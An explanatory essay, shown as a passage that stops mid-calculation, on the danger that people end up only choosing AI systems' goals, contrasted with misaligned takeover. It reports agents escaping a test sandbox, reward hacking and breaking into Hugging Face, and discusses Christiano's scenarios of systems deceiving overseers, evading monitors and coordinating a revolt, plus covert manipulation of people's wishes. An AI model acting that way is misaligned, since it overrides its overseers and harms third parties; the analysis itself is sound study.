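# The risk that people are left only to choose the goals of automated systems

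## What it means for people to select reward functions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are taking over a growing share of planning and skilled work. If this continues, people's part in many decisions may shrink to choosing the systems' goals and accepting or refusing their proposals. Some researchers consider this a serious form of disempowerment, meaning that people lose the ability to shape what happens to them and their society. They think it could happen even if every system did what its users asked. Others hold that whoever chooses the goals stays in charge, like an owner who leaves the daily business to a manager. Still others doubt that the lost power would matter much if everyone lived well without it.

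A selector, as used here, is someone whose remaining part in a decision is to choose the goal, pick among options a machine has produced, or approve or reject a single option. How much power a selector has depends first on what it means to give a machine a goal.

### How a system gets its goal

Engineers usually express a system's goal as a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does or brings about. They then build or train the system to make that score as high as possible. A chess program's reward function can be as short as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing about openings or the value of a queen. If engineers swapped the scores for a win and a loss, the same training would produce a program that is expert at losing.

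The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this way of building machines the standard model of AI. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes, "We define the objectives and the machine does the rest." He traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate "not about ends, but about means". If Aristotle was right, the arrangement is somewhat less reassuring, because it leaves all the deliberation to the machine.

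Some systems use the score to search. A route finder in a car works through possible routes, adds up the cost of each and returns the cheapest. Others learn from the score, by reinforcement learning: the system tries actions, receives scores, and adjusts itself so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. As Russell defines it, the system looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

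r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, typically between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a point now. Lowering γ gives future rewards less weight, so γ is part of the goal too. Because it looks like a technical setting, the person who lowers it may not realize they are making a decision about values.

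For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Developers of chatbots therefore train them partly on human ratings. In the usual method, the system produces two answers to the same question and a person marks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and its predictions serve as the score in reinforcement learning. The reward function is then a learned model, which no one can read through like a formula. People influence it by choosing who does the rating, what instructions the raters get, and which answers they see. For example, a company that tells its raters to favour short answers changes the reward function without editing the training code.

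Selecting a reward function does not guarantee that people get what they intended. Russell argues that people have very little chance of stating objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory, and compares this to the stories in which a person uses a genie's third wish to undo the first two. A system may score well on the reward function while defeating the function's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Training also does not ensure that the system, once in use, will pursue what it was rewarded for.

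Most people who use AI never work with a reward function in the strict sense. They type a request, which also gives the system a goal, though a looser one, and the developer's earlier training shapes how the system interprets it. "Selecting reward functions" is best read as covering everything from the formula to the typed request. A small number of people at a small number of companies control the formula and the instructions to raters, while anyone with an account can make requests.

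### Writing the goal, picking an option, approving a proposal

An invented case shows why it matters which of these jobs a person has. A city uses an automated planner for its roads. The planner scores every plan by

R = −(minutes per trip + *w* × deaths per year)

The minus sign makes long trips and deaths count against a plan. The city council sets *w*, the weight on deaths. The planner has produced two plans:

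| Plan | Minutes per trip | Deaths per year | R if *w* = 0.5 | R if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −25 | −30 |
| B | 24 | 4 | −26 | −28 |

Plan B wins when 24 + 4*w* is less than 20 + 10*w*, that is, when *w* is greater than 2/3. Plan B adds four minutes to every trip and saves six lives a year, so a council gets plan B if it would accept more than 40 seconds of delay per trip to prevent one death a year, and plan A otherwise.

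The choice of *w* therefore determines whether six people a year live or die, but its effect is limited. A council gets the same road whether it sets *w* to 1 or 100. No value of *w* will produce a plan with 21 minutes and 4 deaths if the planner has not come up with one. Changing *w* also can't make the planner account for noise, because the formula has no term for it.

A council that writes the whole goal can address noise by adding a term for it. Writing the goal means deciding what counts and how much. Of the three jobs, this one has the widest effect, because one formula governs every later junction and crossing, including thousands that no councillor will ever look at. The drawback is that the council must commit to the formula early, and may learn what it meant by *w* only when it sees the road.

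Picking among options is more concrete than choosing a reward function. Councillors comparing plans A and B don't need a formula. They can notice that A runs past a school and choose B for that reason, even if nobody included schools in the score. But their choice settles only one case, and somebody or something else drew up the list of options.

The narrowest job is to approve or reject a single proposal. If the council sees only plan A, it can stop A but cannot order plan B, and it may not know that B exists. The value of rejecting A depends on what happens next, which might be a better plan, a worse one, or another decade with the old road.

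In practice the jobs overlap. A council that can refuse as often as it likes, and sees a new plan each time, is close to picking from a list. A council that sets *w* after seeing both plans is also picking between them, though indirectly. Still, a person can lose the wider jobs and keep the narrow one, and outsiders may not notice because a person still signs the document.

### How far work has moved this way

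The most detailed accounts of people working this way come from AI companies describing their own staff. The figures are self-reported, and the companies sell the products in question. The shift has probably also gone furthest at these companies.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how work at the company changes with seniority. New staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified. With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. If machines take over these kinds of work in the same order, people will keep the job of setting goals the longest.

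OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claims that its people still have that job. *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, says that people "still set our research priorities", choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These tasks match the council's three jobs almost exactly. Setting priorities is writing the goal, judging ideas is picking among options, and releasing or pausing a system is approving or refusing. The work in between is mostly no longer on the list.

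In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, an agent being an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. But people were doing more than approving results, since more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced, but this supports the claim about priorities only weakly, because a plan is shorter than the code that follows from it. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

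OpenAI also provides a rare example of people refusing, in which most of the computing power withdrawn from one model went to others. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads the company analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

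Anthropic has tried to put a number on how much of its research the machines now run. For Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company borrowed a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the scale comes with a list of more than sixty research tasks, and its levels run as follows:

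| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, and people work as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves |
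| 5 | Autonomous | AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Level 4 comes close to describing the selector's job. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude had reached that level for 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at level 5. At level 5 there would be no selector either, because the system would find the problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use with nobody involved, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains.

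The trend is easier to believe than the 26 percent figure itself. Epoch AI calls such ratings quite subjective. Anthropic based its figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Because so much of the work is rated level 3 or higher, a small shift in where raters draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads" would also change the figure a lot.

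At Anthropic, software now does nearly all the approving of agents' individual actions, under rules that people chose. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent took it, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Raj reports that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a human being. Engineers presumably also check the work their own agents hand back, so those 50 transcripts are not the only human checking at Anthropic.

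One project shows in more detail what the supervising person does. Bun is a popular set of tools for running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, decided to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many memory errors before a program runs. He estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is his first-person account of supervising the port, which took 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. About 64 copies of the model ran in parallel, at a cost of roughly $165,000, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he too is an insider describing his company's product. Anthropic adds, in a guide to such projects, that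 individual developers there migrated ten code packages in a month.

At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which is faster than anyone can read, and Sumner did not try to keep up. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others received only the changes and an instruction to find reasons the code would fail. The standard for the whole program was Bun's existing test suite, which contained a million assertions about how Bun should behave. The suite did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so it could test the new version as well as the old. In effect, the suite was the reward function, and people had written it over several years for another purpose.

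Sumner did more than the word "selector" suggests. He made the two big decisions, to convert everything at once and to keep the new code as close to the old as possible. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, read over the resulting guide, and tried the procedure on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the copies of Claude began to disrupt one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes, so he had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. For most of the 11 days he read outputs and looked for problems. When he found one, he had the process changed rather than fixing individual lines. This was partly choosing goals, but it was also management by someone who could see how the work was going wrong. A person who could only accept or refuse the finished million lines would have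 had much less say.

This difference worries some researchers. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* described the fear that digital assistants will take over one task after another until their users are only "thoughtless 'approvers'". The phrase is CBS's summary of what "some researchers" believe, and the report does not attribute it to anyone by name. The report links the fear to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many ordinary steps of automation, without machines seizing power. The report is weak evidence, since Sumner was not at all thoughtless and most of the report concerns what might happen.

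Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, gives CBS News a reason why Sumner's case may not last. She argues that people who stop practising a skill lose it, leaving nobody able to repair things when the systems fail. She proposes "strategic friction", fixed points at which the work waits for a person. Sumner had spent a year writing the first version of Bun himself, before language models could help him, so he knew what a bad port would look like. An engineer who joins the project now, and who has only ever approved what Claude wrote, may not know how to recognise one.

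## How this differs from machines acting against human wishes

The engineer who cannot recognise a bad port has lost something, even though Claude wrote the code that people asked for. Much of the public worry about AI is instead about a takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people they should be serving. The two scenarios are easy to confuse because either could leave people with little say over what happens to them.

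A takeover by AI systems requires misaligned systems, but a world where people only choose the systems' goals (a "selector world") could come about even with aligned ones. An AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what the people it serves want, and misaligned if it is trying to do something else.

### Two ways for a council to lose control

Suppose the city council votes for plan B, the road that saves six lives a year. An aligned planner would give the city plan B, but a misaligned planner that pursues a high score by any means might give it plan A and a set of false accident figures. The councillors could discover this by sending someone to count the crashes. If they then tried to replace the planner and it had the means to stop them, an open conflict would follow.

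An aligned automated planner would hand back control of the roads as soon as the council asked. The council still has all its legal powers but can do very little with them, because nobody at city hall has designed a junction for twenty years, the ambulance service relies on the planner's forecasts, and any list of alternatives would also come from the planner.

An outside observer would recognise a machine takeover more easily, at least once it was under way, because machines would be ignoring people's orders. If people were left only to choose goals, the observer would see machines obeying orders and human approval wherever it was required. Before any open conflict, though, the two situations might look the same, because a misaligned planning system that would lose a fight with the people in charge has good reason to carry out their chosen plan for now.

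The remedies also differ. Researchers can try to prevent a takeover by aligning systems, confining them, and monitoring what they do. These measures do not help a council whose automated planner is already aligned. That council needs engineers who still design junctions, or a second source of plans. Keeping engineers would also help if the planner were misaligned, because the city could run its roads without it.

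Two questions sort these cases: do outcomes match what people want, and could people change course if they wanted to?

| | People could change course | People could not change course |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes match what people want | Ordinary delegation | The selector world, as its critics see it |
| Outcomes do not match what people want | A failed but correctable system | Takeover |

A householder who likes her accountant's work and could hire another is delegating in the ordinary way. When Sumner ported Bun, the system failed briefly because the copies of Claude disrupted one another, but he was able to correct it by stopping them from doing so.

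Where the selector world belongs in the table is disputed. Anyone who thinks that choosing the goals keeps people in charge would move it one cell to the left, next to the accountant, because selectors can choose different goals whenever they like. Daily life provides little evidence either way, since satisfied people rarely try to change course. A city that could do without its planner looks much like one that could not until residents want different roads. The ability to do without the planner is also a matter of degree, so a council that would need five years and twice the budget to manage alone belongs somewhere between the columns.

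### An owner whose instructions have no effect

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, described how people could lose control to misaligned machines with hardly any fighting. He imagines a society in which machines do virtually all the important thinking, with perhaps 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. The systems work "at cross purposes" to people, so each person in effect has ten bad employees.

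Dismissing the systems would be hard because there may be nobody else who can do the work nearly as well. To opt out, people would have to coordinate and accept large losses. The systems could also prevent their own dismissal. Christiano says that bad employees on this scale might go well beyond embezzling a little money and seize the mechanisms people would have used to give the work to someone else. He also expects AI systems to run most of the militaries that matter, unless people are really careful.

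Even so, Christiano expects that by default the world will "gradually drift off the rails" without a war, while people have less and less idea of what is going on. He compares humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates but finds that nothing ever really happens, and who cannot work out whom to talk to or hold accountable. He thinks violence becomes likely only if people push back hard, for instance by trying to switch everything off, and he suspects that they won't make much effort.

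The rich person's situation would feel a lot like being a selector. The rich person still has money and can give instructions, but can no longer follow the work. The cause is different, though, because the rich person's instructions would start to work again if the subordinates were loyal and competent. A selector already has such subordinates, and the selector's instructions do have effects within the range of options that the machines provide. The selector's difficulty is knowing what else to ask for.

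In principle, people could find out whether automated systems were following their wishes by giving an order and checking the result. Christiano's earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019) suggests why this check might fail. He imagines investors who try to use their profits to affect the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. If every report comes through the same systems, people may not be able to tell that an order has failed.

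In the same essay, Christiano describes how people might reach that outcome by selecting reward functions. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure over short periods, so people give it measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as reported crime for actual crime, or wealth on paper for control over resources. Powerful systems then find ways to improve the measure without improving what it stands for. A police force, for example, can reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice such problems and fix the measures, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for humans to reason about. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

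By Christiano's definition this is misalignment, because nobody wanted suppressed complaints, though one could object that it is simply the selector world, since people chose the scores and the machines delivered them. He takes the same view of the machines in his later *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, where they pursue whatever people will judge to be good in hindsight. He did not offer that story as a forecast, and placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of three scales, including how hard alignment turns out to be. The definition is easy to apply to a system that hides complaints and can predict that the public would be angry to learn of it, because that system is not trying to do what the public wants. It is harder to apply where people would not mind if they learned the truth.

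### Drift into dependence

An older argument about dependence makes no assumption about what the machines are trying to do. Joy (2000) brought it to readers of *Wired* magazine in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had been troubled by a passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had written it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and wounded many others, including a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but still saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

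In this argument, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results, while society grows more complex. Eventually, people can no longer make the decisions that keep the system running, and they depend on it so heavily that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". This happens without people handing over power or machines seizing it.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if turning everything off at once would be fatal, people might still replace one machine with another or withdraw slowly, just as a city that cannot live without electricity can change its supplier. Aligned machines would presumably help. The argument is much stronger for misaligned machines, because shutting them off was the last resort and dependence has removed that option.

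Kaczynski also considered a future in which people keep control. In that future, the average person might control a car and a personal computer, while a tiny elite controlled the large systems. This complicates the grid, because "people" could include a few who can change course and billions who cannot.

When Joy told the computer designer Danny Hillis about a related worry, that people would merge with machines, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He was probably right, but this is less comforting than it sounds, because the drift happens through people getting used to each change.

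Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reprints Kaczynski's passage alongside other warnings and illustrates the drift with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because the passenger could benefit from a workout. The passenger has less to decide as the car takes over more of the judgement about what is good for them.

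Yampolskiy grants that losing control in this way need not threaten humanity's existence. He also claims to prove that people cannot have complete safety and complete control together, partly because no machine can obey the order "Disobey!". A person could not obey it either, so the paradox is weak evidence about control in practice.

Dependence on automated systems may change people as well as their options. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use the term human enfeeblement for people becoming physically or mentally weaker as a result of help or interference from AI. They call it a serious risk to the value of human society, but they focus on extinction and describe how enfeeblement could lead to it. Enfeebled people and institutions could mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. They might fail to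 recognise that a new system is misaligned or too powerful for humanity to stop, or they might release such a system by accident. By weakening their users, aligned assistants could therefore make it more likely that someone later deploys a misaligned one.

The proposed remedy is for society to agree on measures of abilities such as attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory, and to track them along with physical health, so that a widespread decline would be noticed. This is sensible but coarse, because someone with an excellent working memory may still have lost a particular professional skill.

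Critch and Krueger treat economic displacement as a separate danger. If automated companies could sustain and expand an economy without people, people would lose the leverage that comes from being needed. This loss of leverage is one of the mechanisms behind gradual disempowerment. No one in particular would have decided to create that economy, so no one in particular would be responsible for making it safe.

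### The break-in at Hugging Face

These scenarios are about the future, but in July 2026 machines clearly exceeded what people had allowed them to do. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out of the closed test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. Nobody had asked for this, and OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

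Two staff members of METR, an AI safety research organisation, and a contractor for Redwood Research investigated the agents' activity and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* summarises these findings together with OpenAI's. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to other agents.

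The agents originally aimed only to get better test scores, not to attack another company. Many believed that their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways around the automated scoring. This was reward hacking on a large scale, which is different from seeking power.

The incident belongs with the failed but correctable systems in the grid. OpenAI did not want the outcome and could still respond to it, though not quickly, and it announced stricter network restrictions, more isolated tests and closer monitoring. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, told Hugging Face the next day, and went public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach by then, as Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reported.

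The break-in happened on known dates, had a victim, and involved agents plainly overstepping their limits. Nothing comparable happened during Sumner's 11 days with Claude. People stopped writing Bun because Sumner, who was in charge, made a reasonable decision. The break-in needs some care as evidence about AI in general, because OpenAI stresses that the test conditions did not reflect its normal production environment. It shows what capable agents can do with reduced safeguards, but not how often they would do it with normal ones.

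### Machines that shape what people want

Both questions in the grid treat people's wishes as fixed. If machines changed those wishes and then satisfied them, outcomes would match what people wanted, and people could change course if they wanted to, though they never would. This would count as ordinary delegation under a literal reading of the grid.

Kaczynski imagined a kindly elite that engineers people until they no longer miss having power. He wrote that these people might be happy but "will most certainly not be free". Christiano told Filan that a society whose values have gone down a bad path is "by construction" happy with where it has ended up, and there is nobody outside it to call for another try. Yampolskiy thinks attempts to align a superintelligence with humanity will probably end with humanity adjusted to fit the superintelligence.

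No one needs to intend any of this. Suppose the city scores its planner on residents' answers to a yearly survey. A new bridge would raise satisfaction by ten points. A stream of messages persuading residents that they never needed a bridge would raise it just as much and cost far less. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano contrasts persuading someone with helping them work out what is true. Success at persuasion is easy to count, so a system that learns by trial and error will get better at persuading people much faster than at helping them.

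One way to judge the planner is to ask the residents beforehand, but this test is too strict. People who want a bridge would object to a scheme to stop them wanting it, which suggests that the planner is misaligned, however content they are later. Yet schooling, friendship and work also change people's wishes all the time, often in ways they would have refused beforehand. Asking people afterwards is a worse test, because they will approve of any change that is thorough enough.

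A more useful test is one of method: whether the change would last if residents were told exactly how the planner was causing it. The planner would pass if it changed their minds by showing that the bridge would flood the next district, but not if it ran a campaign that works only as long as they don't notice it. By this standard, covert shaping counts as a machine acting against human wishes, even if nobody resists and everybody is pleased.

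Some influence would pass the test and still be worrying. Christiano expects AI to change how people talk to each other and think about what they want. He counts this separately from a failure of alignment, though it scares him for a similar reason, that humanity does not get many tries. A perfectly open assistant would still affect what its users care about, just by taking part in so many of their decisions. That problem belongs to the selector world, and making the assistant more honest would not remove it.

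### How one scenario could lead to the other

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which AI systems run factories, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war, while other AI systems do most of the monitoring. His optimistic futures also pass through this stage. In them, the systems could take over by acting together but do not try to, and people came to rely on them so heavily only after becoming confident that they would not try. The selector world could therefore be the stage just before a takeover. People there would depend on the machines being aligned, and would have lost the means to cope if they were not.

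In Christiano's account, the systems in such a world might revolt if their expectations of one another changed. A single system that misbehaves will fail while the others would oppose it or alert people, so misaligned systems behave well as long as they expect a revolt to fail. If enough of them came to expect success, each would do better to join, much as in a human coup. A war could trigger this by making it harder for people to notice problems and intervene. Many systems would have to be misaligned at the same time, and people's dependence on them does not by itself make them misaligned. Christiano calls his conclusions somewhat speculative and puts their plausibility in the "tens of percent".

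People might also not notice the change at first. In *What failure looks like*, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces do not carry it out. Until then, the leaders would have believed that they chose the forces' goals, and perhaps that this made them powerful.

Correcting small failures could make a large one more likely. A system penalised for misbehaving may learn to behave, or only to avoid misbehaviour that people would catch. Christiano says it is unclear which it would learn. The measures Avcioglu lists after the Hugging Face incident are barriers and monitoring, which do not in themselves train a model. Training later models on the incident as an example of what to avoid would carry the risk Christiano describes.

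Progress in preventing machines from acting against human wishes could bring closer a world in which people only choose the goals. The better aligned machines are, the more reasonable it is to give them further tasks, and the weaker the case for keeping people involved to check their work. A council that distrusts its automated planner will pay engineers to review its road plans. After twenty years of good roads, the finance committee will question whether the engineers are still needed.

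## The view that choosing the goals keeps people in charge

On one view, the committee could let the engineers go and the council would still be in charge of its roads. The councillors never designed junctions. They decided what the roads were for, and engineers worked out how to build them. If a machine does the engineers' work better, the council gets more of what it wants. Russell defines power, within the standard model of AI, as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do, and by that definition the council has become more powerful.

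### Why cheap prediction might make people more valuable

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have argued since their 2017 Harvard Business Review article, *AI leads to reward function engineering*, that AI makes human judgement worth more. In their account, recent AI lowers the cost of prediction, which they define as using data one has to produce data one lacks. Finding a face in a photograph counts as prediction. A decision also takes judgement, which they define as working out the reward of a particular action in a particular situation. They argue that as prediction gets cheaper, people will use it in more decisions, which will also need judgement.

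Their example is a credit card network that must approve or decline each payment. AI can estimate the chance of fraud, but someone has to decide how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Suppose the network sets the cost of the first mistake at $20 and the second at $180. It should then decline any payment with more than a 10 percent chance of fraud. If an analyst raises the first figure to $60, the threshold moves to 25 percent. The network then approves payments with a fraud risk between 10 and 25 percent that it would have declined before, without the analyst reviewing any of them.

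The economists call this work reward function engineering. Sometimes people do it in advance, as with self-driving cars, which have to act as soon as they have a prediction. When there are too many possible predictions to consider in advance, a person waits for the prediction and then weighs the payoffs. Managers already do something similar when they set and adjust their staff's objectives.

The article also describes a system that learned to go round in circles in a boat-racing game because this scored more points than finishing the course. The economists think this shows why people will keep a central role, since the goal a machine receives differs in most applications from what the organisation wants. This is a slightly awkward basis for human power, because the role shrinks as developers get better at reducing that difference.

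Judgement could also be valuable without giving power to the people who exercise it. *From prediction to transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) connects the two by arguing that decision rights will move to wherever judgement is still needed. That may keep people in charge as a group while many individuals lose their say. If one analyst at head office sets the two costs for every branch, the branch managers who used to rule on doubtful payments have nothing left to decide.

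### A bridge or a tunnel

The economists' formal work gives a more qualified answer than the article. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) write the payoff of a decision as *u*(*x*, *θ*), where *x* is the action and *θ* is the state of the world. Prediction gives information about *θ*. Judgement is the process of working out *u*, which takes time and effort, and the economists assume only people can do it.

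*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) uses a simpler model. For example, suppose a council must choose between repairing an old bridge and digging a new tunnel. Repairing the bridge reliably brings a benefit of $8 million. The tunnel brings $10 million if the rock is sound and nothing if it isn't, and the chances are even. Without a forecast, the tunnel is worth $5 million on average, so the council repairs the bridge. With a perfect forecast, it digs only when the rock is sound, and gets $9 million on average.

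The tunnel may also have effects that no forecast of the rock would reveal. If the rock is sound, the tunnel has a 20 percent chance of a hidden benefit worth another $8 million, such as freeing the riverbank for a park, and a 20 percent chance of a hidden cost of $8 million, such as the ruin of a market that residents love. The two never occur together. In this model, judgement is the ability to notice them.

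| Average benefit, $ million | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices anything hidden | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Someone would notice the park | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Someone would notice the market | 8.0 | 9.6 |

Without a forecast, being able to notice the park is worth $200,000, because the park makes the tunnel worth the risk. Being able to notice the market is worth nothing, since the council wasn't going to dig anyway. With a forecast, the council digs whenever the rock is sound, so the park no longer changes its decision. Being able to notice the market is now worth $600,000, because it prevents a bad project.

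Better prediction therefore raises the value of judgement about hidden costs and lowers the value of judgement about hidden opportunities. This suits a selector fairly well, because noticing hidden costs is what makes a veto useful. Whether judgement gains overall depends on the payoffs. Call the safe payoff *S*, and the tunnel's ordinary payoffs on sound and unsound rock *R* and *r*. For someone equally good at noticing both kinds of hidden factor, judgement gains only if

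*S* − *r* > 2(*R* − *S*)

Here 8 is greater than 4, so the person's judgement gains value. If repairing the bridge were worth $6 million instead of $8 million, the forecast would reduce the value of the same person's judgement from $600,000 to $400,000.

Forecasts can also save people from thinking about situations that never arise. A person who knows which situation is coming can give it their full attention, which is the main reason prediction and judgement complement each other in the 2019 model. The benefit is smaller for someone who thinks quickly enough to work out what to do in every situation anyway.

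The same chapter includes a guess about which decisions people would keep. Machines could handle common situations, because someone already knows the best response to each. They could also handle the rarest ones, where nobody knows anything better than a standard response. People would decide the cases in between, which machines can recognise but nobody has yet worked out how to handle. If the guess is right, the people in charge might have little to do in some emergencies.

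### When machines learn to judge

The three economists' later papers are more cautious about who benefits. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) studies tools that replace skill in carrying out work. It finds that these tools always complement the ability to recognise opportunities to start or improve a process, but may or may not complement other kinds of judgement. This doesn't contradict the tunnel example, where someone had already thought of a tunnel. *Genius on Demand*, also from 2025, predicts that the most brilliant people will move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, AI could displace routine workers completely if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses.

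Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) compare AI to an island of millions of geniuses who will do any computer work for modest wages in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They think the result could be prosperity or instability, depending partly on what everyone else chooses. A more optimistic essay in TIME predicts that many workers will become "Chief Question Officers", who decide what to ask and whether the machine has succeeded.

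Agrawal and colleagues had already described how machines might take over judgement as well. When a machine recommends a project and a person rejects it because of a hidden cost, the refusal becomes data. After enough refusals, the machine can predict when such costs arise and stop recommending projects that have them. The economists see several limits to this. Workers who expect a machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. Some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to provide many examples. People may also keep the necessary information private.

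Chatbot developers have worked around the first limit by hiring people to rate answers and training a model on the ratings. This model predicts human judgement in the sense the economists meant. It may predict badly in unfamiliar cases, but the assumption that only people can supply judgement is much less safe than it was in 2019.

### The last human job

Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, marketing scholars at King's College London, expect machines to take every job eventually. In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, they argue that the last job to go will be "human feedback provider", someone who helps AI understand exactly what people want and when they want it. They point out that AI has repeatedly passed limits that people set for it, in chess, in Go and in reading some chest X-rays. But even a very capable machine would need to learn about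 the people it serves. To work out how much salt to put in each mouthful of a meal, for example, it would have to run experiments on the diner.

They think the job will end once a computer understands people completely, because it could then do anything people can do. That inference is reasonable if "completely" includes everything people know how to do, since predicting every movement of a surgeon's hands, for example, would require knowing a great deal about surgery. But a machine might understand what people want long before it understood all that, and the job would disappear as soon as it could predict people's feedback well enough that nobody wanted to pay people to give it.

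People may also not have a complete set of wishes for a machine to understand. The councillors worked out what they meant by their weight on deaths only when they saw the road, so a machine could not have found their answer beforehand. It might have predicted what they would come to think, but their view would have depended partly on which roads it showed them.

People could lose the job and still keep the right to decide. A voter whose friend can reliably predict their vote still has the vote, which matters if the friend is wrong or the voter changes their mind. Even if people kept the job, it might not give them much power. Tuncdogan and Acar imagine people experiencing simulated realities designed to investigate aspects of the human mind. Because the AI runs this research, those people would be closer to research subjects than to rulers.

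### Machines that keep asking

Russell's alternative to the standard model would give people a larger role. Machines would pursue whatever people want while remaining uncertain about what that is, instead of pursuing fixed objectives.

He describes this as an assistance game with two players, a person and a robot. The robot tries to maximise the person's reward function, which only the person knows. It starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, then revises these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Commands, requests, permissions, choices and even inaction all count as evidence.

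A small calculation shows why such a machine would leave people a veto. Suppose a planner puts a 60 percent chance on a new road being worth +10 to residents, and a 40 percent chance on its being worth −10. If the planner builds the road without asking, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it lets the council stop the road, and the council knows what residents want, the bad road never gets built. The expected value rises to

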